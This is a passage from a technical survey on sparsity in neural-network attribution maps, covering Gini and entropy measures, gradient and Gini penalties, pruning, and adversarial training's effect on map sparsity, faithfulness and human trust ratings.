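The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute attributions, so for the map (1, 1, 1, 5) it is 8. It is a crude measure of sparsity. Dividing every score by ten cuts it to 0.8 without making the map any more concentrated. It can also be the same for maps that differ in sparsity. Hurley and Rickard (2008) point out in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* that (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4) both have a norm of 9, although the first is more concentrated.

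Entropy avoids both problems. It first turns the attributions $a_i$ into shares of the total:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one input has all the attribution and $\ln N$ when $N$ inputs share it equally. Attributions of (1, 1, 1, 5) have an entropy of 1.07, and the maximum for four inputs is 1.39.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, sorts the absolute attributions from the smallest, $a_{(1)}$, to the largest, $a_{(N)}$, and gives the small ones more weight:

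$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{a_{(k)}}{\|a\|_1}\cdot\frac{N - k + \frac{1}{2}}{N}$$

With four inputs, the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. For (1, 1, 1, 5), the weighted sum is (0.875 + 0.625 + 0.375 + 5 × 0.125) / 8 = 0.3125, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.3125 = 0.375. For (0, 0, 0, 1), the weighted sum is 0.125, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. That is the maximum for four inputs, because the index can't exceed $1 - 1/N$ for $N$ inputs. For a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels, the maximum is practically 1.

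Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six requirements. For example, multiplying every value by the same number should leave sparsity unchanged, and adding an input with a value of zero should raise it. Only the Gini index met all six. The L1 norm met one. Of the three entropy measures they tested, one met two requirements and the others met none. They did not test the version of entropy above. It fails only two requirements, because adding a zero leaves the entropy unchanged and duplicating the whole list of values raises it.

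None of these measures depends on where the high scores are. A hundred bright pixels have the same Gini index whether they form a dog's head or are scattered across the background. An index can also look high without indicating much sparsity. The absolute values of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution have an index of about 0.41, not far below the 0.455 that Xu and colleagues measured for an ordinary ImageNet network.

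### The neural LASSO

In a linear model, an L1 penalty on the weights, known as the LASSO, is a standard way to select inputs. The penalty charges the same price for every unit of weight, so an input that helps only a little ends up with a weight of exactly zero. A linear model's weights are also its gradients. In a deep network the two come apart, and Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *The Neural LASSO*, chose to penalize the gradients:

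$$\mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda \Big\| \nabla_x \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \hat{y}_k \Big\|_1$$

Here $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $K$ is the number of classes. The penalty applies to each training example separately, so the network can use different inputs for different examples.

Ross and colleagues measured the effect by counting the inputs in each example whose gradient was at least a tenth of the largest one, and averaging the counts. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, followed by this average count.

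| Dataset (number of inputs) | Ordinary training | L1 on weights | L1 on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (49) | 0.943; 8 | 0.961; 5 | 0.994; 2 |
| Income (89) | 0.905; 35 | 0.910; 15 | 0.910; 9 |
| Deaths from sepsis (47) | 0.708; 35 | 0.816; 27 | 0.827; 20 |
| Newsgroup posts (5,000) | 0.900; 4,167 | 0.862; 269 | 0.820; 35 |

On the first three datasets, the gradient penalty gave the sparsest maps without lowering accuracy. On the newsgroup posts, where the evidence is spread over many words, it lowered AUC by 0.08. Results on images were mixed. On MNIST, the count fell from 408 to 166 and accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.1%, but on CIFAR-10 the count barely fell, from 1,472 to 1,432, while accuracy dropped from 80.9% to 79.3%.

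On the synthetic dataset, the gradient map is right about small changes but leaves out inputs that the prediction depends on. Each label depends on the product of just two inputs, so the average count of 2 looks like the clearest success. But which two inputs matter varies by example, and six other inputs indicate the right pair by having 10 added to one of them. A network can't reach an AUC of 0.994 without using these indicators. Their gradients can still be tiny, because a small change to an indicator doesn't change which pair it indicates.

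The penalty also made the networks less certain of their predictions. Ross and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty limits how quickly a network's certainty can change with the input. Lower certainty would by itself shift raw deletion scores.

### A Gini penalty on the whole dataset

In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) changed both the sparsity measure and the explainer. They object that an L1 penalty can favour the less sparse of two models. A model with weight $w$ on one input has a penalty of $w$, while a model with weight $w/(2p)$ on each of $p$ inputs has a penalty of only $w/2$. They use the Gini index instead, which depends only on the relative sizes of the attributions, so a model can't improve its score by shrinking them all by the same factor.

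Their explainer, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data, which avoids having to choose a single one. It also gives credit to inputs whose local gradient is near zero because the model's output has levelled off.

The penalty applies to the average size of each input's attribution over the dataset. If $\phi_i^\ell$ is the attribution of input $i$ in example $\ell$, and there are $n$ examples and $p$ inputs, then

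$$\bar{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} |\phi_i^\ell|, \qquad G(\bar{\phi}) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\bar{\phi}_i - \bar{\phi}_j|}{2p\sum_i \bar{\phi}_i}$$

and training maximizes $G(\bar{\phi})$ alongside accuracy. This is the same Gini index as before, written in terms of differences between pairs.

The penalty averages the maps before computing the index, so it selects inputs for the model as a whole. Suppose a model with four inputs relies only on the first for half of the examples and only on the last for the other half. Its maps, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), each have an index of 0.75, but their average, (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), has an index of 0.5. A model that always uses the first and last inputs equally has the same average and so the same penalty, although its individual maps are less sparse, each with an index of 0.5.

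This suits a table of medical data, where a column always means the same thing, but not photographs, where it would reward a network for using the same pixels in every picture. For images, Erion and colleagues instead penalized differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, which makes maps smoother rather than sparser. With a strong penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 85%.

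### Predicting survival from 100 patients

Erion and colleagues tested the Gini penalty on NHANES I, an American health survey. They used 35 measurements to predict whether each of 13,000 people would be alive ten years later. Giving each category its own column turned the measurements into 118 inputs. They trained on only 100 people, tuned the strength of the penalty on another 100, and tested on the rest. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples.

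The Gini penalty gave more accurate and sparser networks than an L1 penalty on all the weights. The paired test statistics were 4.3 for AUC and 16.0 for sparsity, with $p$-values of about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-37}$. The $p$-values are so small in large part because the comparison was repeated many times. If the differences between the two methods roughly follow a bell curve, the Gini penalty would give a higher AUC in about 62% of samples and a sparser network in about 87%. So the gain in accuracy looks real but not dependable for any one sample of 100 patients.

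The sparsity result is also less surprising than it seems, because Erion and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which one of the two methods was trained to maximize. AUC is the fairer comparison because neither penalty includes it. The AUC results show that preferring few inputs helps when data are scarce, but they do not test whether the maps are faithful.

Combining the Gini penalty with expected gradients gave a clearly higher AUC than applying a Gini penalty to plain gradients or an L1 penalty to expected gradients, so both changes contributed.

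Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment to study the role of the explainer. They removed the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, from a ReLU network. Multiplying the input by a positive number then multiplies the output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along the line from a zero baseline to the input. The integral in integrated gradients reduces to

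$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

which takes one gradient computation instead of dozens. Removing the biases cost a ResNet-50 1.4 points of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, where an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. On the survival data it made almost no difference.

With the same Gini penalty, this exact attribution gave a higher average AUC than any other method that needs only one gradient. Expected gradients improved as Hesse and colleagues used more baselines per example. It matched the exact attribution at about 32 baselines and did slightly better with more. Erion and colleagues had written that one baseline per example was enough, but in their survival experiment they used all 100 training patients as baselines.

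Hesse and colleagues conclude that better attributions make the penalty more effective. This is indirect evidence that the better explainers reflect what the network uses, because a penalty on attributions can remove an unhelpful input's influence only if the attributions reflect that influence. But using more baselines also makes the training signal less noisy, which could raise AUC by itself. The replication supports choosing a good explainer for training, but it doesn't show how faithful the trained network's maps are.

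### Sparse weights are something else

A network can have few weights and still use every input, as when it averages 100 pixels with one weight each. It can also have millions of weights and depend on a single pixel. In the neural LASSO experiments on the income data, the L1 penalty on weights led to a smaller total weight size than the gradient penalty (55 versus 406) but left more influential inputs (15 versus 9).

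In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and then pruned it. They removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values, retrained, and repeated the cycle until 70% of the weights were gone. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% throughout.

As more weights were removed, the maps became sparser only at first. Their Gini index peaked with about 10% of the weights removed for gradient maps and about 20% for integrated gradients, then levelled off. One reason may be that a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image. Deleting a weight therefore removes a connection everywhere and can't make the network ignore particular pixels.

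Deletion scores followed another pattern. Suwal and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first and filled the gaps with ROAD. For gradient maps, the AOPC was highest with 20% of the weights removed. For integrated gradients, it hardly changed up to that point and was highest with 50 to 70% removed. Sparsity had stopped rising long before then, so sparser maps did not cause this improvement. They did not subtract a random baseline for each network, so the higher scores may reflect more fragile predictions after heavy pruning rather than more faithful maps.

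*Smaller is Better* (2025), a companion study of road-vehicle images, found that attribution maps looked clearer after pruning but were not necessarily sparser, as measured by the Gini index.

### Entropy penalties

More recent penalties often use entropy. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) applies an entropy penalty to the attention weights of text classifiers. An L1 penalty would have no effect because attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so their L1 norm is always 1. Entropy, however, is lower when the weights are concentrated than when they are even. The paper's stated aim is to make attention maps more plausible to readers, which is a different goal from faithfulness.

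*SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah, 2025) penalizes the entropy of SHAP values, which measure each input's average effect on the prediction over the possible orders of adding inputs. The penalty applies to each prediction separately, unlike the Gini penalty of Erion and colleagues. The model is LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Across five classification datasets, average entropy fell from 1.83 to 1.65 and AUC rose from 0.959 to 0.964. Across five regression datasets, average entropy fell from 1.17 to 1.12 and error fell slightly.

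These changes are small, and Saadallah did not run a deletion test. Low entropy is a poor goal on its own, since of the models compared on the classification datasets, a single decision tree had the lowest entropy (1.25) but also the lowest AUC (0.920).

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, ran the idea in reverse. They predicted household electricity use from the readings of individual appliances, and worried that sharply concentrated maps could reveal when people cook or sleep. Their penalty therefore pushes entropy up towards a target $\alpha$:

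$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda(\alpha - H)^2$$

In one house, entropy rose from 5.34 to 6.22 and the average error from 0.113 to 0.126. In the other two, entropy rose by less than 1%, while the error rose in one and fell in the other. The evidence is limited, but the result from the first house suggests that training can make maps flatter as well as sparser with only a moderate loss of accuracy. If so, a map's concentration depends partly on the training objective, and a sparse map does not by itself show that the task needs few inputs.

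### When the faithful map is flat

Consider a model that averages 100 pixels:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i$$

If a model outputs the average brightness of a 100-pixel image, the gradient for every pixel is 0.01, so the faithful map is flat and its Gini index is 0. Any sparse map of this model is unfaithful. For example, a map that puts all the attribution on ten pixels implies that the other 90 don't matter, but blacking out those 90 in an all-white image lowers the output from 1 to 0.1.

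A sparsity penalty can raise the index only by changing the model or by producing a map that misdescribes it.

If the penalty makes the model average ten pixels and ignore the rest, the new map has an index of 0.9 and is perfectly faithful. The new model is as accurate as the old one if all 100 pixels are copies of one another. If each pixel measures the same brightness with its own random error, averaging ten gives a typical error about three times as large as averaging 100. The newsgroup result fits this second case, since accuracy fell as the number of influential words dropped from thousands to 35.

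An attribution map can misdescribe a network even when the explainer computes the gradients correctly. Suppose every pixel in the training images is either 0 or 1. The network could pass 90 of the 100 pixels through a smooth step function that is flat near 0 and near 1 and rises only in between. On every training image, it would still output the average of all 100 pixels, but the gradients for those 90 pixels would be zero, and the map would again have an index of 0.9. The map would be much sparser and the accuracy unchanged, even though the network still used every pixel.

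Integrated gradients with a black baseline would reveal this trick, because the path from black to white crosses the step, so each white pixel gets an attribution of 0.01. That is a good reason to penalize integrated or expected gradients instead of plain gradients, and it may help explain why plain gradients did worse in the survival experiments.

Another safeguard is to require that the selected inputs can do the job alone. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to output both a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each input. Inputs above a threshold form the explanation $S$. The network then runs again with the other inputs replaced, and the training loss is

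$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi \|h(x)\|_1$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of scores and $L_{\text{faith}}$ is high when the second run gives a different prediction from the first. The L1 term alone would shrink the explanation to nothing, while the faithfulness term alone would allow it to include every input.

This rules out a map that omits inputs necessary for the prediction, at least for the kinds of replacement used in training. But the network doesn't necessarily ignore the omitted inputs. In the earlier film review, a short explanation could include "superb" and "moving" but leave out "brilliant", even though the classifier would have used "brilliant" if "superb" had been missing.

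### Preferring the model that uses less

Defenders of sparsity penalties can accept all this and still reply that many models fit the same data about equally well, so it is reasonable to choose the one that uses the fewest inputs. Such a model is easier to check, and in medicine it may need fewer laboratory tests. *A neural network with feature sparsity*, a thesis introducing the LassoNet method, supports the premise. Its networks often performed competitively with far fewer inputs, and sometimes had lower test error than a standard network. In the income data, the neural LASSO cut the influential inputs from 35 to 9 with no loss.

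I think the reply is right when three things are true, and they need checking separately.

The sparse model has to be about as accurate as one trained without the penalty, including in the conditions where it will be used. Two models can score the same on a test set while one depends on a single sensor and the other on five that usually agree. If that single sensor fails, only the second model will still work.

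The model must also have stopped using the inputs that its map leaves out. This is easy to establish for a method that removes an input from the whole model, because changing that input can't affect any prediction. In photographs, the ignored pixels differ from image to image, so even when the maps have a high Gini index, researchers have to change those pixels substantially and check whether the output changes.

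Finally, a sparsity penalty helps only if the question is about the new model. If a hospital wants to know why its current network made a diagnosis, training a sparser replacement won't explain it. A sparse model also doesn't necessarily show where the evidence lies in the data. When Erion and colleagues predicted how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, they noted that an ordinary network can pick one gene from each group of related genes, so they used a penalty that spreads attribution across related genes. The top-ranked genes then matched 155 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. Some of that increase comes directly from the penalty, which used a map of which genes work together. But predictions on new patients also improved, and they did not improve when Erion and colleagues scrambled the map.

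## Adversarial training as an indirect sparsity penalty

Adversarial training produces sparser attribution maps than ordinary training, although its loss has no term for the map. Its purpose is to protect classifiers from images that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the prediction. The network trains on altered copies of its images, with each alteration $\delta$ chosen to raise the loss as much as possible:

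$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far each pixel may move. To find $\delta$, the training program repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the loss, then pulls back any pixel that has gone further than $\varepsilon$. SCAAT restricts a similar search to low-ranked pixels.

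### From the worst small change to the L1 norm

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. Each input has its own limit, so each term reaches its maximum separately. The best choice is to move input $i$ by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$, which adds $\varepsilon |g_i|$. The largest possible rise is therefore

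$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \sum_i \delta_i g_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1$$

Suppose the gradient is (3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The worst change is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and the loss rises by 0.3 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34, which is 0.1 times the L1 norm of 3.4.

To a first approximation, adversarial training minimizes the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the loss gradient. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) states this for the average loss over the data, with a remainder that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. The extra term closely resembles the L1 gradient penalty that the neural LASSO adds explicitly.

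The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, whereas many attribution maps show the gradient of a class score. With two classes, the loss gradient is the score gradient multiplied by $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The two maps have the same pattern, but at $p = 0.99$ the loss gradient is a hundredth the size of the score gradient. The penalty is therefore weakest on images that the network classifies confidently.

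The approximation also gets worse as $\varepsilon$ grows. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image moves by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image moves a Euclidean distance of about 5.5, and the gradient may change a lot along the way. As with saliency guided training, a network therefore can't get a low loss by being flat only at the exact training image.

An adversarially trained network can still get a sparse gradient map if its output stays flat over a distance of $\varepsilon$, as it can in the previous section's network, which passes most of its pixels through a smooth step. If the flat parts of the step are at least $\varepsilon$ wide, small changes to those pixels never raise the loss, and the gradient map leaves them out even though the network uses them.

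### Weak inputs lose their weights

For a model with a single layer, the L1 formula is exact. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, consider losses of the form $g(-y\, w \cdot x)$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $w$ holds the weights and $g$ is a function that never decreases. The worst change turns this loss into

$$g\big(\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y\, w\cdot x\big)$$

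They then ask what one training step does to each weight on average. They shift the inputs so that input $i$ averages $a_i$ in one class and $-a_i$ in the other, and call the size of $a_i$ the strength of the input. Let $s_i$ be the strength, counted as negative if the weight has the wrong sign. If $g$ is also convex, and the input is independent of the others within each class, the expected change in the size of a nonzero weight is at most

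$$\overline{g'}\,(s_i - \varepsilon)$$

where $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss and is never negative. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an input of strength 0.05 loses weight on average, while one of strength 0.5 can gain it. The reason is that a change of 0.1 is enough to carry the weaker input's class averages past each other, so that it points to the wrong class.

The cleaner map is accurate in such a model because the model has stopped using the inputs that the map omits. But those inputs may have been useful. A thousand inputs of strength 0.05 could together identify the class almost perfectly, and adversarial training discards them because the worst change shifts them all at once.

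The penalty favours strong inputs over weak ones, so it makes a map sparser only if the inputs differ in strength. It does not favour using one of two duplicate inputs over using both. If $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, the scores $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ make the same predictions, and their weights have the same L1 norm. Similarly, averaging 100 equally informative pixels incurs no larger a penalty than averaging ten of them.

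Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for one-layer models, adversarial training is equivalent to training for stable attribution maps. In these models, the extra loss from adversarial training equals Chen and colleagues' penalty on changes in integrated gradients, described in the section on augmentation, when that penalty has a weight of 1.

To find out whether deep networks behave similarly, they compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on the weights. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients and by how many points it lowered accuracy. They used logistic regression for the last two datasets, which are tables of measurements.

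| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushrooms | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spam | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

In logistic regression, the two methods had nearly equal effects, as expected, because the weights determine the gradients. In the deep networks, adversarial training raised the index about four to fifteen times as much as the other method did. This agrees with the neural LASSO experiments, where penalizing weights improved the maps less than penalizing gradients did. The results concern only concentration, because Chalasani and colleagues did not measure faithfulness.

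### Choosing the shape of the change

The L1 norm comes from limiting the change to each input separately, and a different limit gives a different penalty. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that when any norm of the change is limited to $\varepsilon$, the largest first-order rise in the loss is $\varepsilon$ times a matching norm of the gradient, called the dual norm. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) work backwards from the structure they want in the attribution map to the changes to train against.

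To get maps that highlight whole patches, they limit the length (the L2 norm) of the change within each patch. The penalty is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's lengths within each patch. The table applies three limits to the four-input gradient with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with the first two inputs as one patch and the last two as the other.

| Limit on the change | Penalty for (3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1) | Penalty for (3, 0, 0, 0) |
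|---|---|---|
| Each input moves at most $\varepsilon$ | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| Each patch moves at most $\varepsilon$ | 0.315 | 0.300 |
| The whole input moves at most $\varepsilon$ | 0.301 | 0.300 |

Setting the three small entries to zero lowers the penalty by 0.040 under the first limit but only 0.001 under the last. Under the patch limit, it lowers the penalty by 0.015, nearly all of which comes from clearing the second patch. Clearing $x_2$, which shares a patch with the important $x_1$, lowers it by less than 0.001. The penalty thus removes whole patches and mostly leaves the pixels inside an important patch alone.

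Gong and colleagues also derive the changes that produce an elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squared gradient to the L1 penalty. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are duplicate inputs, the L1 penalty is the same for $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$, but the squared penalty is twice as large for $2x_1$. Training should therefore split the weight evenly instead of leaving the outcome to the starting weights. In their experiments, the elastic net gave the most similar maps when they retrained a network from new starting weights with a tenth of the training images replaced. They attribute this to the smoother objective, but even splitting may also contribute.

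On ImageNette, the L1 version with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ raised the Gini index of gradient maps from 0.465 to 0.567 and accuracy from 89.0% to 90.5%. With $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the index reached 0.655, but accuracy fell to 78.9%. DiffROAR, a retraining-based faithfulness score explained in a later section, was highest at the smallest budget and fell almost to its level under ordinary training at the largest, so the additional sparsity did not improve faithfulness by this measure.

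Patch-based training raised the index less, to between 0.49 and 0.53. The Gini index can't show whether the maps became more connected.

Adding an L1 penalty on the gradient directly to the loss did not produce clean maps in the examples Gong and colleagues show. Similarly, the neural LASSO barely reduced the number of influential inputs on CIFAR-10. Gong and colleagues attribute their result to the difficulty of optimizing such a loss. The direct penalty also controls the slope only at the training image, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss some distance away from it. Adding random noise to the training images cleaned the maps somewhat, but much less than worst-case changes did.

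Unlike sparsifying a finished map, adversarial training doesn't change the explainer, so Gong and colleagues say that it doesn't reduce fidelity to the gradient map. This is true by definition, since the map is the gradient, but it doesn't establish whether the gradient shows what the network relies on.

They come closer to that question with artificial images, where they know which region distinguishes the classes. The L1 version raised the share of highlighted pixels that fell inside that region from 16% to 31%, and the share of the region that was highlighted from 44% to 65%. But the images also contain a less informative region that shows where the object is. When the scoring gave partial importance to this region, both measures fell, because training had suppressed it too. Neither scoring method measures which region the network uses.

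### A theorem for two-layer networks

The first-order argument describes one image and one gradient. It doesn't say which network training ends up with. Lunk and colleagues prove a result about the final network, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. They study the objective

$$\text{average loss} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) + \lambda\,(\text{weight decay})$$

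For each training point, $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon$ measures how far the output $f$ can move towards the wrong class within a distance $\varepsilon$ of that point, divided by $\varepsilon$. Weight decay penalizes the squared weights.

The theorem lets the number of training examples and hidden units grow without limit while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero in a fixed proportion, so that $\lambda/\varepsilon$ tends to a positive number $\alpha$. The budget must not shrink too fast. With $n$ examples and $n$ hidden units, $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ is slow enough. Some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest achievable loss, and among all such classifiers it minimizes

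$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The integral is the average L1 norm of the gradient over the data distribution $\mu$. The second term, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a two-layer network of unlimited width can compute $f$.

In this limit, the gradient norm only matters for choosing between equally accurate models. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, including a central square where both labels are equally likely, so any boundary through the square is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary. Adversarial training with a separate limit on the change to each input produced boundaries that ran mostly parallel to the axes. Only one input matters when crossing such a boundary, so the gradient there has a single large entry. When the limit applied to the total length of the change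 instead, the boundary ran diagonally and the gradient was not sparse.

The assumptions exclude many practical cases. The data must have continuous densities, with at least one positive at each point in the region, and some function of the kind these networks can represent must achieve the lowest loss. The objective matches standard adversarial training exactly only for certain losses, which do not include the usual cross-entropy. Practitioners also use a fixed budget, so their classifiers are often less accurate than the limiting classifier.

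The theorem also concerns the size of the gradient, which can be reduced without making it sparse. Lunk and colleagues expect the limiting classifier to have a zero gradient at many data points and a sparse gradient near the decision boundary. The zero gradients far from the boundary would be another case of the levelling-off problem.

Their experiments support the link between the type of change and sparsity. They used Hoyer's measure, which, like the Gini index, doesn't change when every score shrinks by the same factor:

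$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs. The measure is 0 when all the scores have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. For (3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1), it is 0.87. In two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training raised it to 0.20, and the paper's own objective raised it to 0.22.

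A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Sparsity rose with the budget when the limit applied to each input, but fell slightly as the budget grew for L2-bounded changes. Weight decay hardly affected it. L2-bounded training did make the network more robust, so robustness alone doesn't produce sparse maps. In an adversarially trained ImageNet network, most gradients were tiny but very few were exactly zero, and many tiny gradients can still add up to a significant amount.

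### Accuracy, stability and smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity, stability and faithfulness on the same networks, comparing ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing step inside the network. ROAD is the most-relevant-first AOPC with debiased filling, so higher scores are better. Output-side instability should be low.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy (%) | Gini, gradient | Gini, integrated gradients | Output-side instability, gradient | ROAD, gradient | ROAD, integrated gradients |
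|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 11.03 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 13.12 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 11.77 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 2.33 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 2.55 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 2.54 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
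| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 2.74 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 2.88 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| ImageNette, with smoothing | 66.6 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by at least ten points on every dataset. Much of that loss may be avoidable on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues used a perturbation budget about 25 times that of Chalasani and colleagues, whose similar type of network lost only 0.57 points. The larger budget raised the Gini index of integrated gradients by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the smaller one.

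On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training concentrated the gradient maps much more than the integrated-gradient maps. If the networks had only stopped using weak inputs, the change should have appeared in both kinds of map. Flattening near each image would mainly affect the plain gradient, because integrated gradients also cover the path from the baseline. But the integrated-gradient maps started out sparser, so they had less room to improve.

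Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the maps change less when they added random noise to the images. But it worsened output-side stability, which they measure as the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the network's class scores, across nearby images with the same predicted class. They conclude that the maps can fluctuate even when the output hardly changes.

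The ratio can also worsen because the output has become steadier. If a map changes by 20% while the scores change by 0.10, the ratio is 2. If training reduces these changes to 15% and 0.05, the ratio rises to 3 even though the map is more stable. Adversarial training aims to keep the output steady, so a smaller denominator probably explains some of the deterioration.

The smoothing step blurs the feature maps after the network's first block, recombines them with learned weights and adds the result to the originals. For gradient maps, it undid about two thirds of the deterioration on Fashion-MNIST and four fifths on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. It kept nearly all of the sparsity but lowered accuracy on ImageNette by another four points. The results also depend on the type of blur. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter made gradient maps more stable by this measure than the ordinary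 network's, but it made integrated gradients less stable than they were with adversarial training alone.

### What raters liked and what deletion measured

Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students did not know which network had produced which map. They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale of 1 to 5: that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it led them to trust the classification.

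| Training | Sufficient information | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 |

Trust ratings rose by 1.06 points with adversarial training, more than their standard deviation. ROAD scores for the same explainer and datasets rose by 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST. The two scales have different units, so these changes aren't directly comparable, but trust clearly improved while ROAD scores barely changed.

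The students also trusted the adversarially trained networks more, even though these made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary test images. Error rates rose from 10.1% to 20.1% on Fashion-MNIST and from 9.1% to 19.5% on CIFAR-10. When asked to choose the most comprehensible map, 58% of the students chose the smoothed version, 27% the plain adversarial one and 15% the ordinary one. Some described the plain adversarial maps as sharp but incomplete.

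Integrated gradients improved more on the ROAD deletion test, gaining 0.07 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The students did not see those maps. The comparison also lacked a random-removal baseline for each network, so the gain could come from more fragile predictions.

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It compares five ordinary and five adversarially trained ImageNet networks using nine explainers. The average confidence of a ResNet-50 was 0.89 with ordinary training and 0.56 with adversarial training. For every group of explainers, adversarially trained networks got better deletion scores and ordinary networks got better insertion scores. Low confidence reduces the area under both curves, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score. Bhusal and colleagues tested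 only images that all three networks classified correctly, which equalizes the networks' starting accuracy but not the margins of their correct predictions.

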